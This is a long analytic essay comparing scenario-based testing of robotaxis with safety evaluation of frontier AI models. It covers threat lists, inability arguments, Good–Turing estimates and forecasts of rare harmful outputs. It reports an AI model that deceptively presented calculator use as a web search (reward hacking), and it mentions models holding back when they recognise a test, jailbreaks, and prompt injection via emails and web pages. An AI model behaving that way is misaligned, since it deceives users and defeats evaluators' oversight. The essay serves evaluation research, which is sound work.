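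Even for cut-ins, a few parameters may leave out something that matters. One can check this directly by running a driver model through a recorded situation and then through its simplified version, as *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) does for the three types of scenario in the UN regulation. If the driver model crashes in one version and not in the other, the simplified version doesn't represent the recording.

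Even if the tests represent the situations a car will meet, they are sufficient only if a car that passes them will also behave well on the road. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo, which runs robotaxis, describes a library of scenarios that its cars might reasonably encounter and have to respond to. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, and Waymo doesn't use them to estimate a crash rate. It treats the results as support for a safety argument that also depends on other methods. This is reasonable, but it means Waymo isn't claiming that the list is sufficient.

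Anyone who claims more faces two objections. The first is that most staged tests run in a simulator, and according to Zhao and colleagues there is no rigorous way to convert the gap between simulator and road into an amount of risk. The second is that a car that stops in its lane whenever it is unsure will avoid many collisions and pass many tests, even if it gets in other people's way. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitely injured anyone, but they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies.

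### What the list leaves out

Some evidence from ordinary software supports the last claim, that the missing situations don't matter much. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They mention it to warn testers that they can spend a lot of effort fixing faults hardly anyone would ever meet. The study also suggests that many of the faults testers miss are individually negligible.

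Thousands of faults that are each negligible may together pose a significant risk. Koopman and Widen therefore doubt that developers can meet ISO 21448's expectation of finding enough hazards before release if the risk has a heavy tail. A rare failure can also be severe, as the case of the pedestrian under the robotaxi shows.

Regulators have mostly not treated a list as sufficient. A 2022 European regulation requires manufacturers to test a minimum set of about ten scenarios and to have a method for generating others. DGITM says that passing a regulator's list should not count as a demonstration of safety, since that would make the regulator responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. It proposes using the list to check the manufacturer's own analysis. If the manufacturer hasn't considered a listed scenario that can occur where the car will drive, the regulator has good reason to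 suspect that the manufacturer hasn't considered everything foreseeable. This seems the most defensible use of a finite list, because finding a gap tells the regulator more than finding none, which is only mildly reassuring.

### Threat lists as the catalogue for AI

For general-purpose AI, the closest thing to a scenario catalogue is a list of threats, and the best-known lists are in companies' safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out the lists of twelve companies as of December 2025. Eleven include biological or chemical weapons. Ten include cyberattacks, and Cohere's includes malware. Only six include automated AI research or self-improvement, three include loss of control or misalignment, and two include manipulation.

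The EU's code of practice has a longer list, which Prandi and colleagues say isn't meant to be exhaustive. It includes discriminatory bias, which few of the companies list, and collusion with other AI systems, which none of them list. Researchers have also published taxonomies of harms and attacks, such as the catalogue of 507 attack types mentioned earlier.

The lists can't all be complete, since they differ so much. Most companies restrict their frameworks to catastrophic harm, which explains part of the difference. Google DeepMind's framework has the most explicit method. It starts from the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow each path. This resembles the procedure in ISO 34502, but it uses no data on how often anyone tries each path.

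Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, is sceptical of collecting harms in this way. A general list doesn't show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it is, or how to look for it. A threat like "cyberattacks" is closer to "collisions" than to "cut-ins", because it identifies something for the tester to worry about but not the situations in which it might happen.

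The severity envelope doesn't work well here either. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is as severe as requests get, but it is among the easiest to refuse because the harm is obvious. A request for one innocent-looking step of the same process is harder to judge. A model that refuses the first may well comply with the second, so passing the most severe test doesn't show that a model would pass the milder-looking ones.

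Evaluation awareness also makes behaviour in use harder to predict. Even if a situation missing from the list is rare, that offers little protection against people who go looking for it. ISO's driving framework excludes misuse and cybersecurity, leaving them to others, while most of the threats on the AI companies' lists are deliberate misuse.

### Who plays the careful driver

The careful-driver standard limits what people can fairly expect of the car. Company frameworks also compare a model with a human, but the human is usually a would-be attacker. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. For its High level, Microsoft also considers how much a model helps people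 with PhD-level expertise. These comparisons measure how much a model could increase the risk of harm, but they don't define how a careful model should behave.

A better analogue of the careful driver would be a careful professional doing the same job. A competent secretary would not obey an email telling them to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and an AI agent should meet at least that standard. Something like this could work for a narrow product. But the regulators' model of a careful driver consists mainly of a reaction time and a limit on braking, yet their two versions were still wrong in opposite directions. Nobody has a model of a competent secretary, let alone of a competent person for every job given to a general-purpose AI. It is also unclear which human could say what was foreseeable when an AI can do things that few people can, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can in cybersecurity.

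"Reasonably foreseeable" still has some meaning for general-purpose AI. For ordinary use, a developer can estimate from past conversations how often a situation comes up, measuring frequency per conversation instead of per hour of driving. For misuse, a developer can foresee the goal without frequency data, because people will obviously try to use a capable model for cyberattacks. But nobody can foresee the particular wording, combination of tools or sequence of steps that will succeed. Developers can therefore use the standard to decide which harms to consider, but not to derive a finite set of inputs to test.

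Khlaaf goes further and says that, without a defined range of use, general models have so many possible applications that evaluating their risk at all is "intractable". This is probably right for the full range of harms, but developers have had a way around the problem for a few catastrophic ones.

### The inability argument

If a model can't do something dangerous, nobody has to check whether it would do it for every possible request. The inability argument has the following steps:

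1. Causing a particular harm requires certain capabilities.
2. Testers tried hard to get the model to show one of these capabilities, with good prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on the task), and with its refusals removed.
3. The model fell well short.
4. Anyone else who tries will therefore also fail, whatever they type.

DeepMind's smallest set of capabilities is useful here because, if every capability in the set is necessary, testers only need to show that the model lacks one of them.

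Driving has no real equivalent because a car needs its dangerous abilities to do its job. It must be able to travel at 110 km/h and steer into the next lane, and either action can kill someone at the wrong moment. The closest equivalent is a physical limit, such as a capped top speed. A shuttle that can't exceed 20 km/h has at most about a thirtieth of the kinetic energy it would have at 110 km/h, whatever its software does. That rules out high-speed crashes, but the shuttle could still run over a pedestrian.

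The argument's main weakness is that it requires the model to have a low probability of completing a dangerous task on every possible input, but testers only have results for the inputs they tried. If their best input succeeds 5% of the time, the highest probability over all inputs is at least about 5%, and it could be much higher.

Testers try to close this gap by putting in more effort than an attacker could and by requiring a wide margin below the dangerous level. Fine-tuning helps a lot because it trains the model directly on the task, without relying on someone finding the right prompt. If a model still fails after training on many worked examples, a clever prompt probably won't succeed either, though attackers may have more time, more money or better examples than the testers.

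The strength of the argument therefore depends on elicitation, which is how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Seven of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. A model that recognises the test and holds back would seem less capable than it is, and fine-tuning may not always undo this. Better tools and prompting methods can also make the same model more capable a year after its release, which is a reason to repeat the tests. An attacker might also obtain a missing capability from a human expert or another model, in which case the model doesn't need that capability, even if it looked necessary.

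The inability argument removes the need for a list of inputs but still requires a list of harms, because testers can only show that a model is unable to do something they have thought of. The argument also doesn't work for harms that require ordinary abilities. An email agent has to be able to forward messages, so its developer must show that it won't forward them to the wrong person. The same is true of most of the propensities in the EU code, including hallucination and discriminatory bias.

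### How far inability reaches after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's two thresholds can be read as two inability arguments. Below High, the company can argue that a model adds little to existing risks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, but OpenAI can still argue that it opens no new route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave up this second argument in September 2026 when it placed Astra at Critical. Its framework has no higher level on which to base another such argument. The EU code would require a developer that has signed it to define one, since each systemic risk must have at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. But a tier above Critical would do little to show whether the model is safe to release, because the harms below it would already be severe.

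To guard against cyberattacks with Astra, OpenAI therefore has to rely on safeguards, which include refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Refusals and monitoring, unlike access limits, depend on the wording of a request, so they have to work on inputs that nobody has listed, against people who can reword a request and try again. All four claims about the list are needed again here, where a failure would do the most damage.

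The argument still works for models that are clearly below a threshold, which probably includes many smaller models, at least until someone gives them better tools. Frontier models seem closer to the thresholds, as in Anthropic's hedged judgement about Mythos 5.1 and novel chemical and biological weapons. For some other dangerous abilities, such as those for which Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark questions, tests may not exist yet.

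## Unknown unsafe situations and how to estimate what has not been seen

Whether a list of tests is sufficient depends partly on the dangerous situations it leaves out. Nobody can test those directly, but driving engineers have a standard way of describing them, and statisticians can estimate how often new ones will turn up.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

A hazardous scenario is one that causes the driving system to behave dangerously. ISO 21448, the standard on harm a car causes without malfunctioning, numbers its four areas of scenarios as follows.

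| Area | Driving example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | A cut-in at 25 metres, which the car handles with light braking | A plain request for a nerve agent recipe, which the model refuses |
| 2. Known, hazardous | A closed freeway lane that the car sometimes enters | Instructions hidden in a web page that an agent sometimes obeys |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | A situation nobody has identified, in which the car would crash | A harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed |
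| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | An odd situation nobody has thought of, which the car would handle | An odd request nobody has tried, which the model would handle |

Discovering that a scenario is hazardous moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. Each version of a system has its own four areas, because whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system as well as the road. A software update can therefore make a safe scenario hazardous again.

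Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) describe the standard's different aims for areas 2 and 3 in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. For known hazardous scenarios (area 2), developers have to evaluate the risk explicitly and change the system until the risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), they have to show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough.

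Engineers often summarise all this as shrinking area 3, but an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. If testers find 500 unknown situations that would each come up once a century across a whole fleet, area 3 shrinks a lot but the risk hardly changes. Finding one that comes up every week would reduce the risk far more.

Developers also have no agreed way to measure how large area 3 is. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) report in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but no metric for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. They reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios, all published before 2023, and concluded that the techniques didn't meet the standard's requirements. Newer techniques may do better, but developers would still need a way to measure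 what is missing.

### New objects and new combinations

A situation can be unknown because it contains a new object or combines familiar things in a new way. It can also be one that the developer knows about but wrongly believes is solved.

Clear examples of new objects are hard to find. Waymo's first recall, in early 2024, came after two of its robotaxis hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it. Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* reports that Waymo found its software had failed to predict the truck's movements because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The pair may have looked unlike anything the software had encountered before, but it consisted of two ordinary vehicles. Most strange objects can similarly be described as combinations of familiar ones. Engineers can also partly prepare for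 new objects, since a car doesn't need to identify a solid object to avoid hitting it.

Waymo's collision of 8 May 2026 is a much clearer case of a new combination. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a robotaxi stopped when one signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account from recall 26E087. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

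Waymo also had to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. One report from May 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision, although the public copy omits the day. According to the report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, went ahead once the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with a passenger car that an officer had directed into the intersection. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. The report does not mention a signal to the Waymo or a blocked view, so those details come from the press accounts of the recall.

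If those accounts are right, the car could handle each part of the situation separately. It obeyed the officer while it could see them, and vehicles block each other's view all the time in city traffic. It apparently lacked the rule that an order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight. Neither a test of hand signals with the officer in full view nor a test of blocked views without an officer would have revealed this.

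There are far too many combinations to test every one. A list of 50 familiar conditions contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Order can matter too, as in the May collision, which required the signal to come before the blocked view.

Conditions can also occur together more often than they would by chance. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to consider whether a triggering condition is more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets an officer directing traffic at one intersection in 10,000, and that something blocks its view of a given spot at one intersection in 100. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together at one intersection in a million. But police direct traffic where it is heavy, and heavy traffic blocks views. If the view is blocked at one in five intersections with an officer, the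 two occur together at one intersection in 50,000, or 20 times as often.

A system's own rules can also conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. In describing the defect, the report mentions that Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. Stopping for school buses and not holding up priority vehicles are both sensible rules, but they conflict when the priority vehicle is a stopped school bus.

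### Situations wrongly believed solved

The school bus problem also shows how a known situation can become a hidden danger. Waymo said it had fully deployed its corrected software by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after Waymo's stated deployment date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

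Something similar may have happened with roadworks. In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, sometimes because they put too much weight on avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo resumed freeway trips that summer. Its cars then had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The causes may differ from those behind the July recall, so this is weaker evidence of a failed fix than the school bus case.

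A developer who wrongly believes an unsafe situation is solved puts it in area 1 (known safe) when it belongs in area 2 (known unsafe). This is arguably worse than not listing it, because testers now have a reason to look elsewhere.

### The same three kinds in AI models

For an AI agent, the closest thing to a new object is a tool or file format it never encountered in training. New combinations seem more important. For example, an agent is supposed to read emails and follow instructions, but doing both at once causes trouble when an email contains a hidden instruction.

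OpenAI identified only one new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Browsing, arithmetic and telling users about a search are all normal for a chatbot, but combining them this way was deceptive.

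OpenAI says that replaying earlier conversations through the new model would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This claim was made in hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, but it suggests that a failure can be unknown simply because nobody has looked at enough ordinary use.

AI developers can easily mistake a known failure for a solved one. A developer might train a model to refuse a jailbreak, try the original wording again a few times, and see only refusals. The model may still comply with another wording, or occasionally with the same one.

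### Unknown to whom

A situation can be common knowledge while its effect on a particular system is unknown to everyone. Any experienced driver knows that an officer's signal still applies after a lorry passes in front of the officer, but Waymo apparently didn't know that its car would behave as if the signal no longer applied.

The developer didn't know about calculator hacking before release. Users may have received answers that involved it without recognising the failure, because the model told them it had searched.

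Outside researchers are at a disadvantage because they can't see a company's traffic. OpenAI tested whether public data could make up for this, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Estimates of how often known misbehaviour would occur were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent conversations. Outsiders can therefore make useful estimates for behaviours they already know to look for, but these figures don't show whether they would notice a new one.

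With misuse, some people who know about a failure want to keep it secret. Someone who discovers a working jailbreak may tell the developer, sell it or use it quietly. Until the developer learns of it, the jailbreak stays in area 3, even if hundreds of people are using it. Most road hazards are different, since nobody benefits from hiding that a robotaxi loses track of hand signals.

### The Good–Turing estimate

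It may seem impossible to estimate the frequency of things nobody has seen, but a log of past observations contains some information about them. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. First, sort the observations into classes. If there are N observations, and n₁ classes have appeared exactly once (singletons), then

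chance that the next observation belongs to a new class ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose a developer has logged 1,000 failures, and 40 of them are each the only one of their class. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new class is then 40/1,000, or 4%. Multiplying this by the overall failure rate gives the rate of new classes of failure in ordinary use. If the system fails in one conversation out of 10,000, a failure of a new class occurs in about one out of 250,000.

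This works because a failure removed from the log at random can stand in for the next one to arrive. It would look new only if no other failure in the log shared its class, which is true of 40 in 1,000. Classes with only one entry were nearly missed, so the number of them is a guide to how much the log has missed.

If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of classes seen exactly once among N independent observations is Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the classes missing from a log of N − 1 observations. The derivation assumes nothing about how many classes exist or how their probabilities are spread, which is useful because nobody knows either for failures.

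The estimate is still fairly rough, because another log of 1,000 failures from the same system would typically contain between 34 and 46 singletons. A log with no singletons gives an estimate of zero even though there may be more failures to find, so putting an upper limit on the remaining risk requires other statistics.

The estimate also covers only new kinds of failure and ignores their severity. School bus violations after a failed fix belong to a class already in the log, so each one lowers the estimate. A developer whose main problem is failed fixes could therefore have a very reassuring Good–Turing estimate.

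### What counts as a new kind of failure

The estimate depends heavily on how the developer sorts failures into classes. If the developer merges similar classes until only two singletons remain, the estimate for the same 1,000 failures drops from 4% to 0.2%. It is zero if all the failures go into one class and 100% if each failure gets its own.

The number of singletons depends on how real cases are sorted. On 20 November 2026, two weeks after Waymo finished its update for hand signals, an officer in Phoenix strung police tape in front of a stopped Waymo car. Waymo's account, reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, is that the tape fell to the ground, the car inched forward, and the officer stepped out and signalled it to stop. One engineer might file this under "police tape" and the May collision under "hand signals", which gives two singletons.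 Another might file both under "instruction still in force but no longer visible", which gives none.

The most sensible rule is probably to put two failures in the same class if the same fix would cure both. The estimate then predicts how often the developer will face a problem that needs a new fix. But the developer has to know the causes to apply this rule, and often learns them only after trying a fix. Choosing the classes before counting, and publishing estimates for both a fine and a coarse division, would at least make it harder to pick whichever estimate looks better.

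Driving engineers have partly agreed on how to classify scenarios. One common scheme, which Birkemeyer and colleagues use, describes a scenario on five levels: the course and surface of the road, its equipment (such as lane markings and traffic lights), temporary changes such as construction sites, moving things such as vehicles and pedestrians, and weather. Reichenbächer and colleagues list several rival schemes, but all of them describe the same roads, and the basic elements of traffic change slowly.

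Sorting failures into agreed classes can still obscure what is new about them. In the Austin crash report, the standard fields record that the Waymo was going straight through an intersection in cloudy weather, inside its operational design domain, and collided with a passenger car. Those fields alone would make it look like an ordinary collision. Only the written description mentions that officers were directing traffic.

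AI developers don't have even this much agreement. The lists of harms in company policies and the EU code differ, and evaluators can classify the same failure by the harm it causes, the wording that triggered it or the training flaw behind it. Even calculator hacking is new only under some schemes. OpenAI was already tracking 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, including lying about tools. Calculator hacking, which deceives the user about a search, could reasonably count as that, but OpenAI treated it as new.

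### Whether failure logs are independent samples

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Failure logs often break both conditions.

The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed truck are a small example. They ran the same software and met the same unusual object, so the two crashes provided about as much information as one. Counting both turns a singleton into a class with two entries and lowers the estimate. The effect can be much larger for general-purpose AI. If someone posts a jailbreak online and 500 people copy it, a log of 1,000 failures with 40 singletons becomes a log of 1,500 with the same 40. The estimate falls from 4% to 2.7%, but nobody has learned anything about the other failures.

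Red-teaming can instead make the estimate too high. An automated attacker rewarded for finding new kinds of failure will produce many that appear only once, which makes new failures seem more common than they would be in ordinary use.

When a robotaxi service expands into new conditions, the distribution of situations its cars encounter changes. Waymo had 672 robotaxis in mid-2024, and its recalls of November 2026 cover 4,488. A log from city streets gives very little evidence about new kinds of failure on freeways. An AI model's users change similarly when the company connects it to new tools.

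Developers log failures in order to fix them, and fixing them changes the distribution too. Suppose a developer successfully fixes the most common classes, which account for 900 of the 1,000 logged failures. Failures become about ten times rarer. Of the original failure rate, about 6% came from classes that are known but not yet fixed, and 4% from classes that nobody has seen. So about 40% of the remaining failures will be of new kinds, and the old estimate of 4% will be far too low.

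The estimate also cannot include failures that nobody recognises. For example, a model's false claim to have searched enters the log only if someone or something checks what the model did. Without that check, all such claims are missing from the log, however common they are.

No one seems to have published a Good–Turing estimate based on a log of an AI model's failures. Testers of ordinary software have used the method to estimate how likely the next random input is to trigger something new. Theorists have used the share of facts that appear only once in training data to put a rough lower limit on how often a language model will make facts up, but this involves counting facts rather than sorting failures.

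An AI developer could try this estimate, and OpenAI's replayed conversations would be a decent starting point because they approximate a random sample of ordinary use. The developer would need to count each user only once per kind of failure, exclude kinds it had already fixed, and use much finer classes than OpenAI's 20 categories. With so few categories and more than a million conversations, there might be no category seen exactly once, and the estimate would then be zero even though OpenAI did find something new in that traffic.

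## Heavy-tailed failures and forecasts of rare model behaviour

A distribution has a heavy tail when very many events, each rare, together make up a large share of the probability. If a system's failures are distributed like this, a developer can fix every failure that shows up in testing and hardly improve the system. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrated this with two imaginary self-driving cars.

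### Two cars with the same failure rate

Suppose each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and each is tested for a billion miles. One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles. Testers see each kind about ten times, and the chance of missing a particular kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the fixes work, almost no surprises remain after testing.

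The other car can meet 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles. It still meets one surprise per million miles, and the test log still contains about 1,000 of them, but nearly all are different. Testers have seen about 1% of the kinds. After engineers fix those, about 99,000 kinds remain, and the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

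A developer can tell the two cars apart from their logs. For the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 kinds would appear exactly once in the log, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be 99%. For the other car, the estimate would almost certainly be zero.

More test driving makes surprises rarer, but very slowly. To double the distance between surprises, testers would have to see half of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, which takes about 69 billion miles. Koopman estimates that one billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

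Real failures would probably be a mixture. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones. The first billion miles of testing then doubles the distance between surprises to about 2.02 million miles, but the second billion raises it only to 2.04 million. Koopman calls this the "testing ceiling".

All of these numbers are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. The example also assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix and that all kinds are equally dangerous. Its other assumptions favour the developer, since testers notice every surprise and every fix works without breaking anything else. The study of IBM software found that most faults were extremely rare, which suggests that large systems do contain many rare faults, but that finding alone doesn't show what share of failures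 they caused.

Simulation makes test miles cheaper but may not add new kinds of surprising events. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of road recordings, with 10 million miles of real test driving as a check. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. It will also be absent from the simulation unless an engineer thinks to add it. If there are many such events, one or another of them will happen in service much more often than once in 100 million miles.

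### How many surprises one fix removes

Developers can reply that they fix more than one event at a time. They add examples to the training data, and the retrained system should then handle similar situations that weren't in the data.

The number of kinds of surprise that each fix removes can greatly change the result. If one fix removes 100 kinds, the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 groups, and each group turns up about once in a billion miles. Testers would see about 63% of the groups, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. If one fix removes 500 kinds, there are only 200 groups, testers miss fewer than 1% of them, and the distance rises to about 150 million miles, more than 50 times as far.

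Koopman accepts part of this reply. In his abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he writes that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. He criticises what he calls a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process.

Koopman is more pessimistic in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which argues that in new combinations of familiar things, a small detail can change what the car should do. For example, a person may be resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". If a fix for one case generalised to the other, the car would learn the wrong behaviour, so a fix has to generalise correctly as well as broadly.

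Koopman also points out that retraining sometimes doesn't fix even the failure it was meant for. He thinks developers need to catch only enough rare situations for people to accept the remaining risk, but he says that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. His evidence is mostly robotaxi news, which shows that surprises continue but not how quickly fixes reduce them.

An estimate of how many kinds of surprise one fix removes would settle the matter, but neither side seems to have published one. A company could make this estimate from its own log by fixing a random half of the recorded surprises and counting how many of the other half also disappear.

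### Rare queries and rare answers

Koopman's surprises are all rare situations. Unusual queries are the equivalent for a language model, but a model can also give a rare answer to an ordinary query. It usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer.

Suppose a model fails once in a million answers. Perhaps one query in a million always fails, and the developer needs to find that query. Or perhaps every query fails one time in a million, and anyone can get a failure by asking often enough. A test that asks a million different queries once each would find about one failure in either case.

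The number of queries also matters. If each of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of rare event occurred once in 100 billion queries, a chatbot handling a billion queries a day would encounter each kind about every 100 days. Its developer could therefore learn in months what would take a robotaxi company far longer, but only after release, when users would already be affected. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent at the scale of real use.

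Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs on their own, removing the randomness of sampling by always taking the model's most likely next token. They fed random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, to three small models and estimated how often the output would be one particular token. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running more than four billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to produce most of these tokens by chance.

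Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a skewed distribution that makes the rare event common, then corrects for the skew. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the skewed distribution than under the real one and it triggers the behaviour, it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The tester still has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which may be the hardest part. So Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need an example of the failure, fitting a smooth distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating it. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

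The experiments were much simpler than real chatbot use. The behaviour studied was the output of a single token, and the inputs came from distributions simple enough to write down exactly, which nobody can do for real users' queries.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare answers from five open models. They gave the models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers.

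| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes can add up over 10,000 samples per request. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer for that reason alone. But the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase in the other models.

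How rare an answer is also depends on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts, but for one rewording the estimate was 19%. That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, though shifts of several orders of magnitude were not unusual.

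### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses rare answers to predict how a model will respond to rare queries. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. A developer may run 1,000 queries and see 1,000 refusals even though one query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and another 10⁻²⁰. The largest elicitation probabilities in the test set, and how fast they grow as the set grows, help predict the highest one in a much larger set.

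The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

When p is tiny, −log p is large, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. The score therefore keeps rising as queries become more dangerous, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the type called Gumbel. In that case, if S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

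log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and ignore the rest, which say little about the extremes. The most dangerous query among n should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. These two points are enough to draw the line in this example.

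| Number of queries | −log p for the most dangerous query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which means that −log p falls by a third. A more naive forecast would multiply p by 100 for each further tenfold increase, because p rose 100-fold between the measured rows. It would give a probability of 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 100 at a million.

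The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the most dangerous query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points reduces this problem, but all ten come from the same small test set.

Jones and colleagues also use the extrapolated line to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, that chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

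### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, which was about misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which had not been trained as an assistant. They made forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

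The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimating is the better error, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

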